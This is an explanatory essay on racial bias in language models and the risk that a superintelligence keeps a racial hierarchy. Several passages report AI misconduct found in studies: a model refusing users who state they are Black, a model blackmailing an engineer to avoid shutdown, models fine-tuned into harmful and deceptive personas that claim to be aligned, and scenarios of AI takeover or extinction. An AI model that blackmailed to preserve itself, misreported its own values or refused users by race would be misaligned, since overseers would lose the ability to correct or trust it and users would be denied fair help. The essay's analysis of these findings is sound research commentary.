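Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stating one's race and of writing in dialect. They asked two small models, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others put the request in African American English and did not mention race. Qwen-3 never refused. Gemma-3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When the request was in dialect, this gap nearly disappeared, although the answers were slightly more negative in tone.

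Most of this difference seems to come from leaving out the statement of identity rather than from using the dialect, although Haq and Saldías call it a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets around the model's safety training. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. There were 630 of these when the user said he was Black, 116 when the request was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no personal details. The dialect was also artificial, because the researchers wrote it with help from a language model.

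Even so, the experiment shows that a model can respond differently to a stated race and to a hint of one. This would explain how the hiring tests and the dialect tests can both be right. Developers train models on human feedback, which rewards good answers and discourages offensive ones. The people who give the feedback will notice an insult to Black people, but may not notice that a model has given a slightly lower score to someone who writes "ain't". Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which had been through such training, had much more favourable stereotypes about African Americans than GPT-3 when asked about them openly, but that its stereotypes about speakers of the dialect were not significantly different.

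In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism inside the models. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, using explicit and implicit questions. In the explicit questions, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". In the implicit ones, they asked it to assign "black" and "white" to "revolver" and "wallet". On the implicit questions, an unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word, here "revolver", 50% of the time.

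| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the link | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: links "black" with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's implicit score fell to 38.5%, a bias in favour of the Black-sounding names that is consistent with the hiring tests. They also found that training had made a smaller version of the model more likely to represent "black" as a colour, and less likely to represent it as a race, when the context was ambiguous. They think the model's safeguards respond only once it represents race. When they inserted a representation of race into the smaller model, its implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports this explanation.

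The most striking number, 91.4%, is weak evidence of prejudice against people. If the trained model treats "black" as a colour, then linking it with guilt may reflect phrases like "black mark" rather than bias against Black people. The score was almost the same, at 93.6%, when the prompt stated that the words were colours. The dialect studies don't have this problem, because their prompts are about a person or a piece of writing.

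The division between stated and hinted race also has exceptions. Karvonen and Marks found that membership of an alumni group, which only hints at race, helped Black candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race, and non-white candidates were still disadvantaged with some adverts. In the side-by-side tests by Kondapally and colleagues, naming the dialects increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason is that people look down on African American English as uneducated as well as Black, but don't look down on Howard University in that way. Training a model not to penalise Black people may not stop it from penalising writing that it treats as bad English, even when the writer is Black.

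### What this means for the claim about machines

In the hiring tests, the direction of the bias has varied with the model, its year and the way researchers asked the question. The tests therefore don't show the lasting ranking that a racial hierarchy requires.

Racial bias in OpenAI's earlier models was a poor predictor of bias in a later one. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the gap moved from 2.12 points in favour of white-coded names in May 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black-coded names in July 2024. Extending that trend to March 2026 would have predicted a gap of about 4.5 points in favour of Black-coded names, but the model that OpenAI released that month showed no clear gap. A forecast based only on the 2023 model would also have been wrong, because it would have predicted a gap in favour of white-coded names. Developers can change a model's treatment of race within a year or two,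 on purpose or by accident, so present bias is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat race. Such changes may not reach situations that the training did not cover, though.

The dialect results are more consistent, since most of the models tested lean against African American English. They also resemble the shift from open to covert discrimination that Bonilla-Silva describes in the United States. But none of these dialect studies included the 2026 models that Vohra and Ravikiran audited, and that audit used only names. A matched-guise test of those models would be the most useful next experiment. If they still rated speakers of the dialect as lazier and less intelligent, that would support the claim about machines much better than any hiring audit has.

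A model's bias matters only if people act on its answers, and they often do. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred some races. Even when the AI's bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face a class action alleging that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use the software. The court has not yet decided whether it discriminated. If it did, the same bias could have counted against an applicant at many companies, whereas a prejudiced manager can turn someone away from only one.

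## Do AI systems value the lives of some racial groups more than others?

Some researchers have tested whether language models value some lives more than others by making them choose between saving people from different groups. Hiring tests can't measure this, because they only show which applicants a model would select for an interview. The models often favoured some nationalities, religions and races over others, and in the best-known test of race they usually ranked white people last. The ratios calculated from the models' answers can look shocking, but they depend heavily on the wording of the question and the mathematics used to calculate them.

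### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method that most later tests borrow. It works as follows:

1. Describe many outcomes that differ in the group and the number of people, such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims being saved from terminal illness.
2. Show a model two outcomes and make it answer only "A" or "B". Repeat the question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.
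3. Give every outcome a utility, a score that is higher the more often the model picks that outcome over others.
4. For each group, fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people saved.
5. Find how many people from one group have the same utility as a given number from another. The ratio is the exchange rate between the groups.

The third step allows for inconsistent answers by treating the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 0.69 and the variances add up to 1, the model picks the outcome with the higher average about 75% of the time.

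GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives, and one atheist life as worth about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues see these as deeply ingrained biases, and note that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

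Nationality is only a rough guide to race, since Americans belong to many races. It is also closely tied to wealth. GPT-4o's ranking of 11 countries began with Nigeria, Pakistan and India and ended with Germany, Britain and the United States, roughly from poorest to richest. The model might favour Nigerians because it associates Nigeria with poverty, not because most Nigerians are Black. Mazeika later said the team had tried to rule out differences in healthcare by adding that the patients "would otherwise die", and that this changed the utilities very little. But this test doesn't rule out a general preference for people in poor countries.

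### Why the ratios can be so large

In the formula, b is the utility of saving one person, because ln 1 is 0. The slope, a, measures how fast utility rises with the number of people saved. Suppose groups A and B have the same slope, but B has a higher b. Saving n_A people from group A is worth as much as saving n_B people from group B when:

a ln n_A + b_A = a ln n_B + b_B

Rearranging this gives the exchange rate:

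n_A / n_B = exp((b_B − b_A) / a)

If the difference in b is 0.69, the exchange rate is about 2 when a is 1, but about 31 when a is 0.2. The table compares two imaginary models with these slopes, assuming the variances add up to 1.

| | a = 1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks group B when the numbers are equal | 75% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Picks ten people over one from the same group | 99% of the time | 68% of the time |
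| Lives from A that equal one life from B | 2 | 31 |

Both models favour group B equally often when the same number of people would be saved in each group. The second model's exchange rate is far higher, at 31, only because the number of people saved hardly affects its choices. The ratio therefore mostly reflects this insensitivity to numbers rather than prejudice.

Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate slope for each group, so the exchange rate can change with the number of people. Suppose group A has a slope of 1 and b = 0, while group B has a slope of 0.5 and b = 0.69. One person from B is then worth two from A, but a hundred people from B are worth only about 20 from A. The model favours B when one life is at stake and A when a hundred are. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single exchange rate, which would hide this reversal.

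They also exclude groups whose utilities fit the curve badly, with a mean squared error above 0.05. This removes some unreliable results, but not models that barely respond to numbers, because a nearly flat line fits nearly flat data well. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o's ratios are inflated, but nobody can tell a strong bias from a weak response to numbers without seeing the slopes as well as the ratios.

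Later work gives some reason to worry about this. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 sets of seven outcomes, each running from the least to the most desirable version of the same thing. They had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with consistent values should never pick a better version less often than a worse one, but on average the models passed this test in only 59.5% of cases. They did best on outcomes about life and species, passing 68% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 89% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning was the most consistent model overall, yet its choices hardly changed between the worst and best versions. A model can apparently be consistent while responding only weakly to how much good is at stake, and this combination can produce enormous exchange rates.

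### Applying the method to race

The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) applied the method to race, using newer models. Most valued white lives least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5 valued lives of the other races almost equally and a white life at a twentieth of those, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, valued all races almost equally.

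Arctotherium expected that Chinese models might differ, but DeepSeek V3.1 was almost indistinguishable from GPT-5. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' utilities become more alike as models grow more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data causes this. Arctotherium thinks xAI probably made Grok egalitarian on purpose, and doubts that the other companies intended their models' rankings.

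Taken at face value, these ratios support the claim about machines, but with white people at the bottom. Ali and most other writers on whiteness and AI expect the reverse order.

However, the models may be reacting to the names of groups rather than to the people in them. Arctotherium also tested immigration categories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least, although the two labels describe largely the same people. The word "white" could cause a similar problem because it often appears in writing about racism and privilege. Replacing "white people" with "Irish Americans" or "people of German descent" would test this. If the penalty disappeared, the model would be responding to the word's connotations.

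A different kind of test found no consistent penalty for white people. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often models decided for or against people of various groups in moral dilemmas. The table gives the difference in percentage points, so a positive number means the model favoured the group more often than it decided against it.

| Group | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
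|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +2.0 | −8.2 | −4.7 |
| Black | +1.4 | −2.4 | −6.7 |
| Hispanic | −4.1 | −15.8 | −3.3 |
| Muslim | +7.3 | +3.5 | +4.8 |
| White | +2.2 | −3.1 | −3.5 |

White people don't come last in any column. Most of the differences are small compared with the margins of error, but DeepSeek's bias against Hispanic people is clear. The task was different from the one in Arctotherium's blog analysis, and the Claude and Gemini models were newer, so the results don't refute that analysis. But they make it hard to argue that models from these companies share one ranking of races that appears regardless of how researchers test for it.

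### Spelling out who dies

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran the GPT-4o experiments with the released code and questioned what the model was choosing between. The original prompts describe two observations about the world and ask which implied state of the world the model prefers. A model could read this as a choice between two pieces of news.

Suppose you hear that doctors have cured someone of malaria. If the patient is in Nigeria, where malaria is common, this is simply good news, but if the patient is in the United States, you might wonder whether there is an outbreak. You could reasonably prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerians more than Americans.

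Nostalgebraist therefore reworded each option to state both who would be saved and who would die. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. The gaps shrank sharply with the new wording. The value of one Japanese life fell from 6.2 American lives to 1.7. The value of one atheist life fell from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4, which nostalgebraist thought might not be distinguishable from equality, given the noise in the method.

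Mazeika replied that the team intended the model to compare news this way. People die of terminal illnesses everywhere, Mazeika added, so hearing about patients in one country shouldn't suggest anything else about that country. This is a fair answer to the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why the gaps shrank so much when the prompt made the stakes explicit.

Mazeika also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared this to the difference between quick and careful thinking in people. This matters in practice because a system that helped decide who gets an organ transplant would probably reason first, though one that had to sort casualties in seconds might not.

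The rewording changed the size of the gaps but not the order of the groups. Nigerian lives still ranked above Japanese lives, which ranked above American lives. Muslims still ranked above atheists, who ranked above Christians. So the results may reflect a real preference, though the original ratios greatly exaggerate it. A hospital that acted on an exchange rate of 1.7 would still be committing a serious injustice.

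### Allowing the model to choose neither

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. GPT-4o compared lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, a hierarchy of countries appeared, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair of countries.

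Forcing the model to choose doesn't by itself explain a ratio of ten. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no preference tend to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Because the team averages over both orders, such a model counts as choosing each outcome half the time, and its exchange rate should be close to 1. GPT-4o may also have learned to answer "no preference" to sensitive questions, just as models that praise Black people when asked about them directly may still mark down a Black dialect. If a model consistently favors one group when it has to choose, it has a preference even if it says it has none.

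In broader experiments, Khan and colleagues showed that the answer format can change a model's answers even when the topic is not sensitive. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

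They also asked the models to compare cover letters written to express different cultural values, such as individualism or a long-term outlook. The models' preferences changed when they rated the letters separately instead of side by side, and when the prompt told them to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Asking the models for reasons before a rating had some of the largest effects. A researcher who used only one format could easily mistake the effects of that format for the model's cultural values.

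### Asking the same question inside a task

People rarely ask a model whose life it values more, but they do ask it to write things that involve such judgments. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the forced choices five models made when asked directly with those they made when writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The choices covered 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven regions of the world.

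The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. This is weak evidence of how the models rank people, because every model could be expected to put preventing a nuclear war above receiving a dollar. The order of outcomes within the category of human life was among the least stable, although the stability varied by model. In Qwen3-30B, the correlation between the two most different tasks was 0.42, while in Claude Sonnet 4.6 it never fell below 0.96.

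Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. They define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues count lives, so we can't use this figure to estimate how much Arctotherium's ratio of 20 would change if someone put the question inside a news article.

Models may still have some stable values despite this instability. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares about 150,000 model answers with human survey data and finds a stable core of values in advanced models. It describes the values a model expresses as a distribution rather than a fixed point. On this view, a model could reliably value human life even if its ranking of different people's lives changed with the task.

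### The values dashboard

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* (2026) applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The Center is a research organisation where Mazeika and several of his co-authors work. The dashboard ranks prominent people, companies and countries, but not races, and it doesn't test whose lives the models would save.

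The Center asks the models two questions about each pair of countries: which country's growing influence they would welcome more, and which they trust more to be a force for good. The models see every pair in both orders and give a brief reason before choosing, with extended reasoning switched off. The Center then converts the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. When one country leads another by 400 points, the model is expected to pick it about ten times as often.

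These country rankings are poor evidence about race. If a model rated Norway as more trustworthy than Russia, the difference would probably reflect their governments, and most people in both countries are white. The rankings also don't show how much a model values people's lives, because someone can distrust a government and still think its citizens matter as much as anyone else. Elo scores can't be converted into exchange rates between lives because the questions don't specify numbers of people.

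### Would a model act on these preferences?

The tests show that some models, when forced to answer quickly, choose some group labels over others more often than chance would explain. This is evidence of a bias that developers should investigate. It is much weaker evidence that a model has a settled ranking of races, and weaker still that it would sacrifice 20 white people to save one Black person.

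Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that utilities guide what models do. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika argued that what a language model says is effectively what it does. Nostalgebraist replied that no painting was in danger and that a model can probably distinguish a questionnaire from an emergency. Mazeika's point holds for a chatbot giving advice. But an AI agent that dispatches ambulances also has a location, a patient's symptoms and a list of available crews, and any of these could outweigh a slight preference for a word.

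A better test would measure a model's exchange rates between races, then have the same model run a simulated emergency service in which the patients' races vary but nobody asks about race. The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran came close to the second half of this test and found no clear racial gap in medical triage, but it used different models from Arctotherium's and could have missed a small effect. If a model with an exchange rate of 20 sent ambulances equally fast to patients of every race, the rate would describe only how the model answers questionnaires. If white patients waited longer, that would be the first strong evidence from life-and-death decisions that AI systems value some racial groups more than others, with white people ranked last.

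## Would a superintelligence keep the racial patterns it learned?

The racial patterns in today's models vary from test to test and have changed within a few years. A superintelligence would keep such a pattern only if the pattern became part of its aims and persisted through further training and gains in intelligence. A system whose aims have nothing to do with race could still rank people by race as a side effect.

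### How a racial ranking could enter an AI's aims

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. To predict well, the model has to learn how different kinds of writers, including racist ones, would continue a passage. After training on many segregationist speeches, it can write a new one. At this stage, it can imitate racists without sharing their aims, just as an actor can play a slaveholder without approving of slavery.

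*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this distinction. The paper studies fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably make the models behave badly in unrelated areas, but fine-tuning on artificial pairs of instructions and answers based on the same content did. If racism works the same way, training a model on racist documents does less damage than training it to give racist answers.

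Human ratings are a second source of aims, because training on them makes the raters' blind spots part of what the system is trained to match. Developers also usually train a "preference model" to predict the ratings, and any mistake it makes affects every answer it grades. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, using a preference model to select training examples of ethical behaviour gave worse results than using a simpler filter. They think the preference model was a poor judge of good behaviour in the unfamiliar situations they were studying.

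Developers can also write principles down, as Anthropic does in its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. But a principle can sound neutral and still have unequal effects. For example, "obey local law" would have required a system in apartheid South Africa to sort people by race. A model may also know its principles without adopting them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and got different answers when they asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?"

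Finally, developers may train a system on a proxy, something they can measure that stands in for what they want. A bad proxy can create a racial ranking even if the training text, the raters and the written principles are free of racism.

### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

In the 2010s, many American hospitals used commercial software to help choose which patients with complex needs would get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program through the 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

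The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care. Insurance records show spending but don't measure need directly, so the program predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

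But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or get time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also mention distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons. Because they cost less, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

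To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new programs on the hospital's own records, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Doctors had the final say over enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

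These figures describe one hospital more than ten years ago and a program far simpler than a language model, so we can't use them to judge how health software treats Black patients today. But the mechanism is still relevant, because a more intelligent program would have made the same mistake. The racial gap was in the costs themselves, so even a perfect prediction of costs would have reproduced it, and the remedy was to predict something other than costs.

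### Whose values?

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, see the health program as a conflict over values as well as a technical error. They argue that large American health systems chose such software to cut costs, at the expense of other aims such as reducing inequality in care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for a scheme partly meant to save money. If the buyers mainly wanted to save money, the program was aligned with them, and the failure was in the choice of values it was given, which was made without asking the patients.

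AI systems may not simply absorb the values of rich white Westerners. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compares 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. Most of the models had values further from those of even the closest country than any two countries' values were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the people of any single country did. The comparison covers ten broad values, such as tradition and power, not racial attitudes, but it suggests that a superintelligence trained in a similar way might have values that no existing society holds.

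Models with similar broad values can still make different decisions. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 100 American crowdworkers on 30 ordinary tasks. All six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers on 21 tasks, and the models differed from one another on 27. When asked to divide a maths class into study groups, the crowdworkers and GPT-4o often spread the strongest students across the groups, while the other five models separated students by apparent ability. Even though nobody had mentioned race, this separation would partly segregate the class in a school where test scores differ by race.

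Asking everyone what they want would be fairer than asking only the buyers, but somebody still has to combine the answers. Suppose a town has eight people from one racial group and two from another, and an AI system has to decide whether shops should search everyone from the smaller group at the door. The eight like the idea a little because it makes them feel safer, so each rates it +2. The other two each rate it −7. The total is 16 − 14 = 2, so the system approves the searches.

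The majority doesn't need to hate anyone for this to happen. Suppose the minority is a share p of the population, each person in the majority gains g, and each person in the minority loses h. The average favours the policy whenever:

h / g < (1 − p) / p

A policy can raise the average even if each member of a minority loses almost four times as much as each member of the majority gains, when the minority is 20% of the population, or almost 19 times as much when it is 5%. A developer could avoid this by giving each group a veto, or by choosing the policy under which the worst-off person does best. But the average, the veto and the worst-off rule can each favor a different policy, so choosing between them requires a value judgment.

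Training on ratings can override a minority of raters even more completely. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer an answer that rewrites a customer's African American English in standard English, and 20 prefer one that leaves it alone. In a common method, developers give each answer a reward, and the difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the rewrite, here ln(80/20), or about 1.39. They then train the model to maximize its reward. With enough training, the model will rewrite the dialect nearly every time.

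### Would reflection remove racism?

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an aim for superintelligence that he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together, and it would act on that rather than on what they want now. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed, and it would give objections more weight than proposals.

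In the town of ten, this might work well. If the eight learned that the other two stole no more than anyone else, most of them would probably lose interest in the searches. Many people also wish they were less prejudiced, so becoming more like the people they wish to be would help.

But some racists wish to be more racist. A committed segregationist may be ashamed of his friendship with a Black neighbour, and he would end it if he became the person he wanted to be. More knowledge and a longer shared upbringing might change his mind, but that is partly a question about human psychology, and nobody has evidence about people who have reflected for the equivalent of centuries.

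The requirement that wishes agree may therefore protect minorities better than reflection does. Even if the eight still wanted the searches, the two would object, and the system would not act. However, the requirement protects people from new harms better than from old ones. If the eight already owned all the shops and the town disagreed about sharing them, the system would let the eight keep them. The protection also depends on whose wishes count. Yudkowsky meant everyone's, but a company that extrapolated only its own employees' wishes might leave out the people who would object.

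Nobody knows how to build such a system, and Yudkowsky doesn't recommend the idea for a first superintelligence. Researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, over that of a median human, though it would be close. Matching the median human is a low bar on race, since the median person in many societies has accepted some kind of racial ranking. Hubinger was much more worried about future systems than about current ones.

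### What greater intelligence would correct

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have a racial ranking as a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. The usual argument for the thesis is that knowing facts helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't by itself determine what those goals are. Some moral realists disagree because they think a sufficiently rational mind would recognise moral truths and act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence would see that a racial ranking is unjustified and give it up.

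The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that a racist superintelligence is likely. An anti-racist one is just as possible. The thesis implies only that we can't rely on intelligence alone to prevent a racist one.

A better reason for optimism is that much racism rests on false beliefs. Suppose a system whose goal is to make profitable loans rejects Black applicants because it wrongly predicts that they will default. Better predictions would correct the mistake and increase profits, because the system loses money on each good borrower it rejects.

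Human racists have often changed their beliefs about race while keeping the same racial hierarchy, as white Southerners did after slavery. This suggests that their beliefs were partly excuses for a hierarchy they already wanted to keep. A machine would need such excuses only if it already wanted a racial hierarchy or had to persuade people who did.

Greater intelligence would therefore help if the system was mistaken about people. It would not have helped with the health program, whose predictions were already good. If the ranking was one of the system's final goals, greater intelligence would make things worse, because the system would be better at enforcing the ranking.

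### When narrow training changes a model's character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the wider effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have responded to the intention the code suggested as well as to the code itself.

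A popular explanation is that a model learns many characters, or "personas", from its training text, and that bad examples lead it to adopt a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same internal pattern, which was present in the model before fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

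A model might therefore become racist without any racist fine-tuning data, because the malicious characters in human writing include slaveholders and Nazis. One of the fine-tuned models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) wrote that all genders must follow their roles "without question to maintain order". A model that recommends a strict gender order could plausibly recommend a racial one too.

But human writing also describes malicious machines that want to destroy everyone. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a test that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including discrimination and hostility to humans in general. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. Most earlier studies reported only the overall rate, which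 can't show whether a model has become more likely to rank races or more hostile to everyone.

Emergent misalignment also seems too inconsistent, so far, to sustain a racial order. A government that wanted to keep one race in power for centuries would need officials with steadier views. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, because a misaligned model answers some questions much worse than others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning makes a model play many kinds of characters in a cruder, more all-or-nothing way.

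In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting versions gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. If a racist model did the same, its developers would not discover the racism by asking it about its values.

### Do corrections hold in new situations?

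Developers have already changed the direction of racial gaps in hiring tests, so they can correct some patterns. But a superintelligence would also make decisions unlike those in any hiring test. The best evidence on whether corrections carry over to such decisions comes from studies of other kinds of misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI system can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

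Training worked better when Kutasov and colleagues used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The model did as well on the test dilemmas after training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations as it did after 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it did better in a broader assessment. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories involved blackmail.

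They think when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. If racial patterns work the same way, a model that treats job applicants equally could fall back on old racial associations when it faces an unfamiliar decision, such as who gets the first homes in a new city.

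Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that the model learned from science fiction how an AI is supposed to behave. Models could pick up ideas about race in the same way, because they also learn from stories about white androids. But the AIs in these stories more often threaten everyone than take the side of one race.

The same company's most recent assessment, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes problems harder to catch. Racial bias was already hard to catch by reading what models wrote, because their explanations for biased hiring decisions never mentioned race.

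Training a model to behave well early on doesn't protect it permanently either. In *Alignment Pretraining*, four models learned from text that portrayed AI in different ways. Extra examples of well-behaved AI improved one model's behaviour at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements did survive further training, but that training rewarded good behaviour.

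The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to fix ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Similar agents could probably reduce bias against African American English, because matched-guise tests already measure it. But they could not target a racial pattern that nobody had thought to test for, and a superintelligence may differ from today's models in much more than size.

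### Which failures would produce a racial hierarchy?

A badly misaligned superintelligence would probably treat all humans alike. If it wanted as much computing power as possible, it would have no reason to treat a Swede who got in its way differently from a Nigerian who did. The result might be human extinction rather than a racial hierarchy.

A superintelligence might still use race for a while. Colonial rulers often recruited soldiers and officials from one favoured local group. An AI system that still needed human help could do the same, even if it was indifferent to every group. This would create a real hierarchy, but the system would have no reason to keep it once machines could do the humans' work.

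For a racial hierarchy to last, the AI would have to keep people alive and continue to distribute power or resources among them unequally by race. This requires a more limited alignment failure than one in which everyone dies.

| What goes wrong | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The aim has nothing to do with people | Maximising computing power | Extinction of every race, perhaps after a period of divide and rule |
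| The system becomes hostile to humans | A malicious machine from fiction | Harm to everyone, possibly extinction |
| The system becomes a human kind of racist | A persona based on segregationists | A racial hierarchy, or the extermination of some races |
| The system values some races' lives more than others | Rankings like those in the forced-choice tests | A racial hierarchy, perhaps with white people at the bottom |
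| The aim is to satisfy average preferences | Searching a minority at shop doors | A racial hierarchy, if the majority keeps wanting one |
| The aim is a proxy that tracks race | Spending on care standing in for need | A racial hierarchy, for as long as the proxy tracks race |
| The aim is fair but some beliefs are false | Wrong predictions about who repays loans | Unfair treatment that shrinks as the predictions improve |

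A racial hierarchy could also arise from a system that is aligned in the narrow sense of obeying its owners, if those owners chose a racist aim.

The proxy seems the most likely of these failures to produce a lasting hierarchy. It requires no racist persona or hostile majority, and greater intelligence wouldn't correct it. It can also sustain itself. Suppose two racial groups are equally ill, but a health service spends $10,000 a year on each patient in one group and $8,000 on each patient in the other. A superintelligence takes over the service and divides each year's budget in proportion to the previous year's spending. The second group will get 20% less per patient every year, however large the budget grows, unless somebody notices the gap and still has the power to change the rule.

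## Could the people who control AI make a racial order permanent?

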